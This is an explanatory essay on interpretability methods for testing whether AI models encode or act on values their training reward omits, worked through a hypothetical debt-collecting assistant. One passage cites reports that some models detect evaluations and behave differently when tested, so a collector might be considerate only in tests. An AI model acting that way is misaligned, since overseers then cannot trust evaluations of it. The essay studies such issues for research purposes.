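# Testing whether models internally represent values their training signal never mentions

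## What is being tested, and what would count as representing a value

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Developers train a network towards something they can measure, such as correct answers, high ratings or money earned, and these measures leave out much of what people care about. The network's internal activity may still carry information about a person's dignity or hardship, and researchers can look for it there. Most of the systems they study this way are large language models, the networks behind chatbots, but some are agents that learn from reward alone and never see human text.

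### Training, activations and the tools for reading them

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over a large body of text produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback: the model writes several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more probable. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then use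 its scores in place of human ratings. They can also reward the model for completing a task, without using raters. The training signal is whatever updates the weights. Depending on the stage, it can be next-token prediction, human preference labels, a reward model's scores or task reward.

The network computes in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. The prediction of the next token depends only on the final vector at the last position, so anything in the prompt that affects the prediction must affect that vector.

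If prompts that mention a job loss produce systematically different activations from prompts that do not, the difference defines a direction, or concept vector, in the space of activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from the activations alone. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes the component along that direction. Unlike a probe, steering and ablation change the computation, so they can show whether the model's behavior depends on a direction.

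### A reward that is silent on a value

A hypothetical assistant collects debts for a lender. It reads case files, writes to debtors and can offer terms. Its developers started from a base model and rewarded it only for the money it recovered. It receives two files with the same debt and the same missed payments. The only difference is that one debtor stopped paying after losing a job.

Hardship, dignity and mercy enter this story at different points. Hardship is a fact about the person, the job loss, and it sits in the file before the assistant has done anything. Dignity concerns how the assistant acts: its letter can state the debt plainly, or it can humiliate the reader. Mercy means giving up something the lender has a right to, such as a late fee that the debtor really does owe. (Cancelling a fee that the lender charged by mistake would only be correct.)

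To define silence exactly, describe any behaviour by a pair (v, w), where v records how far the behaviour respects a value V and w records everything else about it, including its results. The reward R is silent on V when

R(v, w) = R(v′, w) for all v, v′ and w.

Two letters that each bring in $400 earn the same reward, even if one is courteous and the other degrading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned of this problem, noting that an objective confined to one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" towards the rest.

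Training can affect a value even when the reward has no term for it. Suppose humiliating letters recover more money. Then w changes along with v, and training favours humiliation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) has a theorem of this kind. An agent maximises a proxy that rises with some attributes of the world and omits others, under a constraint that limits all the attributes jointly. If the optimisation settles at a point, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The theorem concerns outcomes, though, and implies nothing about what the agent encodes. A collector that humiliates people because doing so recovers more money might well contain detailed information about what people find humiliating.

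The definition is awkward to apply to mercy. If the debtor would have paid the fee, waiving it loses money, so merciful and strict behaviour differ in the money collected as well as in mercy. A clean comparison needs a fee that the debtor could never have paid. Hardship is also difficult to test, because a job loss predicts missed payments, and knowing about it helps a collector even when the reward gives no weight to considerate treatment. These values are also missing from the training signal in only one stage of training. The base model had already learned from human writing, in which people often lose jobs and resent insults.

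### Encoded, used, held as a value

Saying that a model "represents" a consideration can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. The consideration counts as *encoded* when a stated method recovers it from the model's activations on cases that weren't used to build the method. It counts as *used* when changing the encoded information changes the model's behavior in the relevant way. The model *holds it as a value* when it is disposed to give the consideration weight without being asked, even when that means giving up something else.

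The debt-collection model could encode hardship without using it. A probe might detect the job loss almost perfectly, yet both debtors would get the same letter with the same terms, and ablating the job loss would change neither letter. The probe would be detecting information that the model read from the file but didn't use in any later step.

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, found directions for two facets of expressed empathy in three language models, one for recognising another person's state and one for resonating with it. Probes could read both. Adding the resonance direction in a Qwen model raised an automated score for emotional warmth by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, about 26% of the natural gap between the model's replies to emotional and to neutral prompts. The gain was about 8% of the gap in a Llama model and 4% in a Gemma model. How well a probe could read a direction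 was therefore a poor guide to how much adding it would change the score. Adding the recognition direction left the score flat, but the scoring instrument was too coarse to distinguish a small effect from none, so this is weak evidence either way.

A model could also use information about hardship without valuing leniency towards people in hardship. Suppose a debt-collection model offers instalments to a debtor who lost a job, and stops offering them once a researcher ablates its representation of the job loss. The job loss affects the decision, but perhaps only because instalments recovered more money from people without wages. In that case, the model will stop being lenient when leniency becomes less profitable. A harsher collector might use the same information to time its demand before the severance pay runs out. Or the effect might depend on an instruction, so that the job loss softens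 the letter only when the prompt says "treat vulnerable customers gently".

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, come closer than most to the third claim. They wrote requests that put two values in conflict, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional, where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. They then predicted from the model's activations whether its reply would sacrifice the value that ought to take priority. They fitted these readouts on prompts with an explicit priority rule and tested them on requests without one. Before the model had written a word, the readouts scored 0.73 to 0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 to 0.54 for a classifier given only the text. When they steered the model, going from a negative to a positive push along their directions moved a judge's rating of the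 trade-off by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

So nobody has to ask the model to prioritise a value, and favouring one value means giving less weight to the other. This still doesn't show that the model holds a value, because steering shows that researchers can change the outcome, while a disposition is what the model does without steering. The models had also been instruction-tuned, so it is doubtful that their training never mentioned honesty or harm.

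Asking the model what it values is not enough either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to compare a model's stated values with its behavior. The model first rates each of ten basic human values, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, as one to encourage, treat neutrally or discourage when advising a particular user. It then writes the advice, once directly and once after four steps of explicit reasoning. A debt collector model that endorsed benevolence in its ratings and then sent the degrading letter would show a gap between its stated values and its behavior.

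### When an internal state counts as a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) adapts three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science to language models. A model's activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property.

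Harding pairs each criterion with a test. A probe that succeeds on unseen inputs establishes that the activations carry the information. To test for use, one removes the information while disturbing everything else as little as possible, and checks that the output gets worse "in an expected way". In Harding's example, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about singular and plural should make the two about equally likely. If the model switched to "was" instead, its performance might drop, but the drop would not be evidence that it had used that information. To test for misrepresentation, one corrects the information and looks for an improvement. Suppose the file mentions a closed factory, but the collector's activations place the debtor among people with jobs, and the letter demands full payment. If correcting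 that state yields a more fitting letter, the state was misrepresenting the debtor, an error that is only possible if the network has some information about employment.

Harding judges "worse" by a measure of goodness that belongs to the task, which creates a problem for reward-silent values. If that measure is the training reward, here money recovered, then ablating information that affects only the courtesy of a letter can never lower the score, and the tester would miss every use of dignity that left the amount recovered unchanged. But Harding allows tasks for which nobody optimised the model, so the tester can instead score how the letter treats its reader.

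Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, avoids the difficulty by dropping the link to success. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Information here means mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Carrying information is easy and not enough for representation. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink at the printing works, but it represents only the streets, because people use only the street information to find their way. Someone who holds the map the wrong way round reliably gets lost because they are using it, so Yetman rejects the misrepresentation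 criterion. The argument suits the present subject because a collector that exploits someone's job loss to pressure them is using the information just as much as one that responds with leniency.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues the opposite: a real representation must be able to be wrong by the system's own standards, and a language model that predicts the next token well makes no mistake by those standards, whatever an outside interpreter thinks. By the same reasoning, a collector that overlooks the job loss and still gets the money makes no mistake either. This is a serious objection to saying that the collector *believes* the debtor has a job. It is a much weaker objection to saying that the information is "encoded" or "used", because those terms mean only that it can be recovered and that it makes a difference, respectively.

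Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for belief, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Applied to hardship, accuracy means getting clear cases right. Coherence means giving "she lost her job" and "her employer let her go" the same reading and "she kept her job" the opposite one. Uniformity means that the same method works on medical bills and car loans. These standards are hard to meet. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested truth probes that had scored above 80% on common facts, and accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

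Accuracy is harder to define for dignity than for hardship. Whether someone lost a job has a settled answer, but whether a letter humiliates depends partly on who reads it, and a tester may have no firmer standard than agreement among human judges. The criteria are also limited because Yetman's account covers only states that are supposed to fit the world, as a map does, and excludes states like desires, which set a target for the world to meet. A collector could meet all the criteria for hardship and still give the debtor's hardship no weight for its own sake.

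### Why behaviour alone leaves the question open

The letters alone cannot show whether a model represents a value, because different mechanisms can produce the same letters. In principle, a look-up table, which stores an output for each input, can reproduce any finite pattern of behaviour without representing anything in Yetman's sense. Yetman argues that actual language models do not always work like this. One of his cases is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. This is evidence against pure memorisation in Othello, but it does not establish whether a gentler letter reflects the debtor's circumstances or just the soft phrasing that tends to surround "lost her job" in ordinary prose.

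*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls the shallow possibility "moral mimicry" and gives it as the reason for looking inside the model. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call it the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding. Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. If the collector sends both debtors the same letter, it may still encode the difference between them. This could happen with a reward-silent value because nothing in the reward favoured showing that difference.

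Behaviour is also inconsistent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' answers vary when researchers repeat a question, so it treats a model's expressed values as a distribution. One considerate letter is therefore weak evidence. Some models can also tell an evaluation from real use and change what they do, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an international review of the field. A collector that does this might be kind only to debtors in tests.

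An economist can infer people's beliefs by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read every activation in a model, alter one, and run the model again from exactly the same starting point, which they cannot do with a person. For example, they can remove the job loss from the collector's activations, leave the case file unchanged, and compare the letters written with and without the change.

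## Checking what the training signal says about the value

Finding dignity in the collector's activations is evidence about values absent from the reward only if dignity was absent from it. The collector's base model had already learned from human writing, so a tester has to check each stage of training separately.

### Text, demonstrations and written principles

Pre-training text almost always covers mercy or dignity, because it includes novels, sermons, court judgments and complaints about debt collectors. To check, the tester searches for the value's names and then runs a classifier to find passages that involve the value without naming it, such as a story about a landlord who forgives the rent. The tester should also read a random sample of the passages the classifier rejected. If a sample of 300 contains no case, the true rate could still be about 1%, which is ten million passages in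 a billion rejected ones. If the developer hasn't published the text, the tester should assume that it covers the value and limit any claim of absence to later training stages.

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen base models on two public datasets meant to teach general instruction-following. They used text similarity to find examples relevant to 11 contested topics, then had GPT-4o classify each as supporting, neutral or opposing. In WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, 72.3% of the sampled examples were neutral. In Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, 67% were supportive. Training shifted the models' answers toward the stances common in their data. On immigration, the probability of a neutral answer from a small Llama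 model rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat and by 0.01 after training on Alpaca. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions, so a dataset's stated purpose is no evidence that it doesn't express any.

Training data can also shift a value when a content search finds no mention of it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models opposite leanings on survey questions that divide people by party, education or religion. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets: pronoun puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics. Student models trained on these answers picked up their teacher's leaning in every combination the researchers tried, although the data contained no opinion questions. The tester therefore needs to know which model wrote the training answers and whether that model had learned the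 value.

Developers may also write down principles for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The tester can search such a document for the value and for rules that imply it, such as "be courteous to customers". But a principle affects the weights only if it reaches the data or the reward, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that outsiders don't know how the Model Spec translates into data collection. The book also leaves open whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values, so raters may still have favored dignity even if the document omits it. A value that the document does name can still be ambiguous. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people who all seemed to want truthfulness defined it in conflicting ways.

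### Preference labels

A preference label records which of two answers a rater chose. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, made an early attempt to audit such data for values. They sorted 6,501 examples by hand into seven categories, trained a classifier on them and ran it on three datasets, including HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 170,000 answer pairs. In HH-RLHF, the category for justice and rights, which includes treating people with dignity, made up 1.76% of the chosen answers and the same share of the rejected ones.

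Those shares could be equal even if the training signal does carry information about the value. The classifier labelled the user's request together with the answer, and both answers in a pair follow the same request. It also read at most 128 tokens, so in a long conversation it may not have reached the point where the answers differ. In one example, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" The classifier could easily have put a reply with directions to a seller in the same category.

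Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF and another popular dataset, UltraFeedback, took nearly identical stances. Most pairs differed in length, tone or writing style. This is better evidence that the training signal leaves out immigration or abortion, but not that it leaves out dignity, because a courteous letter differs from a degrading one largely in tone.

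For a more direct check, the tester first classifies each answer on its own by how much it respects the person. The tester then keeps the pairs whose answers differ in how respectful they are but are otherwise similar, and counts how often raters chose the more respectful one. With 400 such pairs, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points, so a result of 52% could reflect either indifference or a small preference. Inconsistent raters can also distort the count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

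### Leanings that no label supplied

Even if the labels carry no information about a value, a reward model trained on them may still reflect it, because developers usually build reward models from language models that have already learned from human text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten public reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer (roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens per model). A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored "love" highest, while the same developer's reward model built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest. Words for some minority groups scored near the bottom. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in rejected or unsafe training examples. If so, a reward model could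 penalise mentioning a group even though no rater intended it.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) then measured the difference between the two families. They gave six reward models built on Llama and four built on Gemma 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They took 263 words from a dictionary validated by psychologists, covering agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). As answers to the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The effects were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages differed by about two fifths of a standard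 deviation. The ten highest-scoring tokens included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models. On the positive questions, the Gemma models also favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity, while the Llama models favoured words for authority and fairness.

The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that a Llama and a Gemma language model assigned to 82 of the nouns, before and after instruction training. To rule out differences in preference data as the cause, they trained reward models from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. They repeated the experiment with 13,000,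 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data shrank the gap, with roughly 100,000 pairs needed to mitigate it. A reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap with the other two remained at the largest data size. Two reward models from another group still differed after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the leaning too.

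The two reward models were trained on identical data, so the labels can't explain the difference between them. But the labels probably did carry some information about agency and communion, since training moved the models towards each other. One-word answers are also very different from letters to debtors. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can favour a value more than its labels account for, so a tester who finds nothing about a value in the labels still has to test the reward model trained on them.

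### Scoring matched pairs

Suppose the lender doesn't want to wait months for payments. It fine-tunes a language model to predict how much money a letter will bring in, and uses the prediction as the collector's reward. Nobody has told this reward model anything about dignity, but its scores could still depend on it. To check, the tester writes 200 pairs of letters. The letters in a pair have the same debtor, facts and terms and about the same length, but one is courteous and the other degrading. The tester scores all the letters and subtracts the degrading letter's score from the courteous one's in each pair.

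The numbers in this example are invented. The average difference is 0.04 in favour of courtesy, with a standard deviation of s = 0.50 across the n = 200 pairs. The standard error is 0.50/√200, or about 0.035, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.11. The interval includes zero, so the tester has found no clear preference. The smallest average difference that this sample had an 80% chance of detecting is

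δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n ≈ 0.10.

Whether 0.10 is small depends on how strongly training responds to the score. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result of reward training:

π_r(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where π_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π_r is the probability after training, r is the reward and β sets how far the reward can move the model. A score difference of Δ therefore multiplies the odds of the courteous letter over the degrading one by exp(βΔ). If β is 10, a difference of 0.10 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A reward difference that the test would often miss could nearly triple the odds of courtesy. To detect a difference of 0.02, which multiplies the odds by only 1.22, the tester needs (2.8 × 0.50/0.02)² = 4,900 pairs.

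The average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. If courtesy raised the score by 0.30 on 80 medical debts and lowered it by 0.13 on the other 120 debts, the average would still be 0.04, even though courtesy affected the reward for both kinds of debt. Checking many groups separately produces false alarms by chance. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under ten kinds of perturbation, uses a statistical correction to control the rate of false alarms, and the same kind of correction would work here.

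The tester should add two sets of control pairs. Pairs of equally courteous paraphrases show how much scores vary with wording alone. Pairs in which one letter states the wrong amount owed show whether the reward model responds to a difference it should detect. If it scores those letters the same, then finding no score difference for dignity is only weak evidence that the training signal ignores dignity.

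A clear preference for courtesy in the scores might be inherited, or it might reflect a correct prediction that courteous letters recover more money. The tester can compare the scores with actual payments to find out which. Either way, the training signal favours courtesy, so later courtesy from the collector would not be evidence that it acquired a value the signal never mentions.

### Reading the reward model's components

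Some reward models have labelled components, but looking for "dignity" among the labels is not a good substitute for scoring pairs. ArmoRM, an open reward model, computes 19 component scores. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced ArmoRM, describes taking an existing reward model and training only a last linear layer to predict ratings from eight datasets. A second small network sets the weight of each component based on the prompt. As *reward-lens* (2026) stresses, these weights change from prompt to prompt, so no single component is the reward.

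*Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether the components match their labels. Each component scored pairs of answers, and the audit measured how often it gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. Guessing would get 50%. On the first 800 pairs of HH-RLHF, only "readability" reached 65%, the audit's threshold for passing. "Safety" scored 52% and "helpfulness" 43%. On RewardBench, whose pairs isolate particular abilities, 17 of 19 components passed, and "safety" scored 85%. The audit then used HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities, to build pairs whose answers differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the others.

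| Component | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, pairs targeting that quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 65% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 64% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 64% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 61% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 58% | 95% |

According to the audit, the components roughly match their labels, but ordinary preference data can't show this because many qualities vary at once. The verbosity results support this well, but the helpfulness results support it less. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the "safety" component picked the better answer 71% of the time and the "helpfulness" component 67%. Many components were also correlated, with rank correlations of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.86 between safety and honesty.

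The audit warrants caution. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against work written with language models. The audit reports that 18 of 19 components passed on overall HelpSteer2 preferences, but four of the five in its table score below its 65% threshold on those preferences. It also discusses "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness" components, which are not among ArmoRM's 19 published objectives, so some scores may belong to components with other names. The five qualities in the table match published objectives, but ArmoRM was trained on them using an earlier HelpSteer dataset, which makes its success on HelpSteer2 less surprising.

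ArmoRM's reward may depend on dignity, mercy or hardship even though none of its objectives has those names, because a component can respond to far more than its label suggests. Reward models can also contain relevant features that nobody planned. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a feature whose activity rises with human preference and which GPT-4o interpreted as covering privacy, respect and responsible communication. For reward models without labelled parts, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI developed ARGO, which turns a reward model into a readable list of criteria. The list can suggest which values to test, but a value's absence from it is only weak evidence that the reward doesn't depend on that value, since a short list may leave out small preferences. The tester still needs to score matched pairs with the complete reward.

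### Task reward

A reward computed by a program is much easier to check. If a coding model earns one point when its program passes the tests, the tester can read the code that awards the point and run matched programs through it. Two programs that behave identically will earn exactly the same reward, even if the comments in one insult the reader, so the tester doesn't need statistics. The original collector's reward is similar if it depends only on payments. Deducting points for upheld complaints would make the reward depend partly on dignity, and so would having a language model grade the letters' quality as a small part of the reward.

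In GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, the model samples several answers to one prompt and training favours those that score above the others. Liu and colleagues point out that the signal weakens when the answers earn similar rewards. That happens when a courteous and a degrading letter recover the same amount. But if degrading letters recover more, training indirectly favours them, so the tester should also use the training logs to compare how much money each kind of letter recovered.

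### What to write down before claiming silence

The tester should complete this record before looking at any activations, so that probe results can't influence the decision about which stages never mention the value. The entries continue the invented example.

| Item | Entry for the debt collector |
|---|---|
| Value, with a pair that defines it | Dignity: two letters with the same facts and terms, one courteous and one degrading |
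| Stage that the claim covers | Reward training only |
| Earlier stages | Pre-training text unpublished, so assumed to cover dignity; demonstrations written by another chatbot, leanings unknown |
| Data search | Terms and classifier used; 300 rejected passages read, no missed cases, so up to 1% possible |
| Source of the reward | Predicted payment, from a reward model built on a public language model |
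| Paired scores | 200 pairs; mean 0.04, interval −0.03 to 0.11; smallest detectable difference 0.10 |
| Effect of that difference on training | Odds of courtesy multiplied by up to 2.7 at β = 10 |
| Indirect pressure | Payments after courteous and degrading letters not yet compared |
| Claim | Silence not established; repeat with 4,900 pairs |

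## What training by reward alone keeps and discards

Suppose the lender builds its next collector from scratch, using a network that starts with random weights and never sees human writing. The network's input for each file is a row of numbers, such as the amount owed, the number of missed payments, and a 1 for a lost job or a 0 for none. It picks one of a few stock letters and learns only from the money that comes in. A collector built on a pretrained language model would already contain much more before this training began. The tester should decide what result to expect from a hardship probe before training the probe, because almost any result looks natural in hindsight.

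### Why an unrewarded fact might stay readable

The job loss may simply survive. It is in the input, so a probe can find it in later layers unless some layer destroys it. Random weights mix it with the other numbers, but a linear probe can often undo the mixing. The network can't add information about the debtor that the file lacks, however. If one layer produces the activation Z₁ and the next computes Z₂ from Z₁ alone, then for any fact X

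I(X; Z₁) ≥ I(X; Z₂),

a theorem known as the data processing inequality. Information about the job loss can stay level or fall from layer to layer, and a reward that ignores the job loss gives no particular reason for it to fall.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to name one feature of an object, such as its shape or colour, while the other features varied independently. Some images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training made the target feature easier for a probe to identify and the irrelevant features harder, but accuracy on the irrelevant features stayed above chance.

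Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, ran a sharper test on networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any judgement. A probe on a network trained on this data could still identify the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data (guessing gets 50%). Much of this accuracy came from word vectors learned in earlier training on other text. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy fell to about 63%, whether or not tense could help with the task.

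The researchers also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. They put a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the answer. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which probably have less room for useless information. Both studies used labelled examples instead of reward, but a fact that the reward doesn't depend on is in a similar position, since nothing directly pushes the network to keep or erase it.

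A network can also keep a fact because using it increases reward, as when a job loss predicts missed payments. It can even learn to compute things that aren't stated in any input when doing so increases reward, such as what will happen three letters later.

Training is less likely to keep a feature that only correlates with reward. Suppose job loss does not affect payment, but most of the debtors who lost jobs live in one town, and people in that town pay less. Training therefore favours encoding the town, and a probe for job loss will partly succeed by reading the town. Job loss itself might even become harder to read. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on a task where shape and colour each predicted the right answer perfectly. Afterwards, colour was almost perfectly readable, but shape was less readable in some layers than before training. The networks favoured whichever feature had been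 easier to read at the start.

### Why the network could afford to lose it

Reinforcement learning theory gives a reason to expect the opposite. A network with limited room does better to ignore whatever makes no difference to reward, and the theory defines those differences exactly. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, give the standard definition. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group G of bisimilar states,

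R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a).

R is the immediate reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to G. Bisimilar states give the same immediate rewards and lead to equivalent states, so an agent can treat them as one state without losing reward.

In a small invented example, a file is either new or on an instalment plan, and the debtor either has a job or has lost one, so there are four states. The table gives the average payment after each letter.

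| State | Letter demanding full payment | Letter offering instalments |
|---|---|---|
| New, has a job | $150, file closes | $100, moves to "on plan, has a job" |
| New, lost job | $150, file closes | $100, moves to "on plan, lost job" |
| On plan, has a job | $100, file closes | $100, file closes |
| On plan, lost job | $100, file closes | $100, file closes |

For each letter, the two new files bring in the same money as each other, and so do the two files on a plan. The four states therefore reduce to two, "new" and "on plan". Instalments bring in $200 in total and a demand brings in $150, so the best policy offers everyone instalments. A network that discards all information about the job loss earns exactly as much as one that keeps it.

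The same holds for an agent that plans with an internal model of its environment. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, ask only that the model give each policy π in a chosen set the right expected return in every state:

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s), where v_π(s) = E_π[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The successive rewards are r₀, r₁ and so on, γ discounts the later ones, and ṽ_π is the return that the model predicts. If a model predicts the return correctly for every policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment, no matter what else the model gets wrong. In this example, a model in which debtors gain and lose jobs at random between the two letters predicts every policy's return correctly, even though it is badly wrong about people's lives.

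If debtors who lost their jobs default on the second instalment so often that it brings in $20 on average instead of $100, the network can no longer merge any of the four states without losing information that affects its earnings. The two new files still bring in the same money straight away, $150 from a demand or $100 from an instalment letter, but the letter now leads to states with different rewards. Instalments still bring in $200 in total from people with jobs, but only $120 from people who lost their jobs, which is less than the $150 from a demand. If half of the debtors lost their jobs, the best policy averages $175 per file, while a network that can't tell the two groups apart averages at most $160.

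A bisimulation metric turns the all-or-nothing test into a distance:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [(1 − c) · |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a))].

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts relative to the present, and W measures how far apart the two sets of possible next states are. With c = 0.5, the two files on a plan are 0.5 × 80 = 40 apart, and the two new files are 0.5 × 40 = 20 apart. In the original example, both distances were 0.

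A hardship probe would now succeed, but the reward makes the network keep a forecast of the second payment. The debtors could also include someone who lost a job but has savings and will pay both instalments, and someone who has a job but gambles and will default. For earning reward, the jobless debtor with savings is equivalent to an employed one, and the gambler is equivalent to someone who lost a job and can't pay. Someone morally concerned about hardship would group these people differently, and would be unlikely to recommend the policy this network learns, which is to demand everything at once from people who have just lost their income.

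These results describe information a network can lose without earning less reward, but ordinary training may not remove it. To make a driving agent ignore clouds and weather, Zhang and colleagues added a loss that pushes the distances between activations to match bisimulation distances. A collector trained only on payments has no such loss. Even with one, the outcome depends on the metric. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the conventional bisimulation metric fails to represent certain distinctive situations and relies on weights fixed in advance.

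The case for discarding also weakens as the demands on an agent or its model grow. In their earlier paper, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test. The model must correctly predict the immediate reward plus the discounted average of some function of the next state, and that function can be any assignment of numbers to states, not just the expected returns of a policy. Adding policies and functions to this test shrinks the class of acceptable models until only a perfect one remains. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. Suppose an agent achieves any combination of goals, each up to n steps deep, with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Its choices then reveal every transition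 probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1. In the proof, the agent receives either-or goals, and its choice between the two options shows which is more likely to succeed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

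An agent that could bring about any outcome for a debtor, including a new job, would therefore have to contain information about how likely people are to lose and regain work. A collector with a single goal would not have to contain it. Richens and colleagues also show that it may be impossible to learn anything about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes.

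### Concepts that agents learned because they helped

The clearest evidence for usefulness comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planner that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. They guessed that planning would require two concepts for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept could also have the value "never", meaning that the agent will not do this again.

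Linear probes trained on 3,000 episodes used only the agent's activations at the square in question. On new levels, they far outperformed probes that read the raw board. The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets, and in some levels the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

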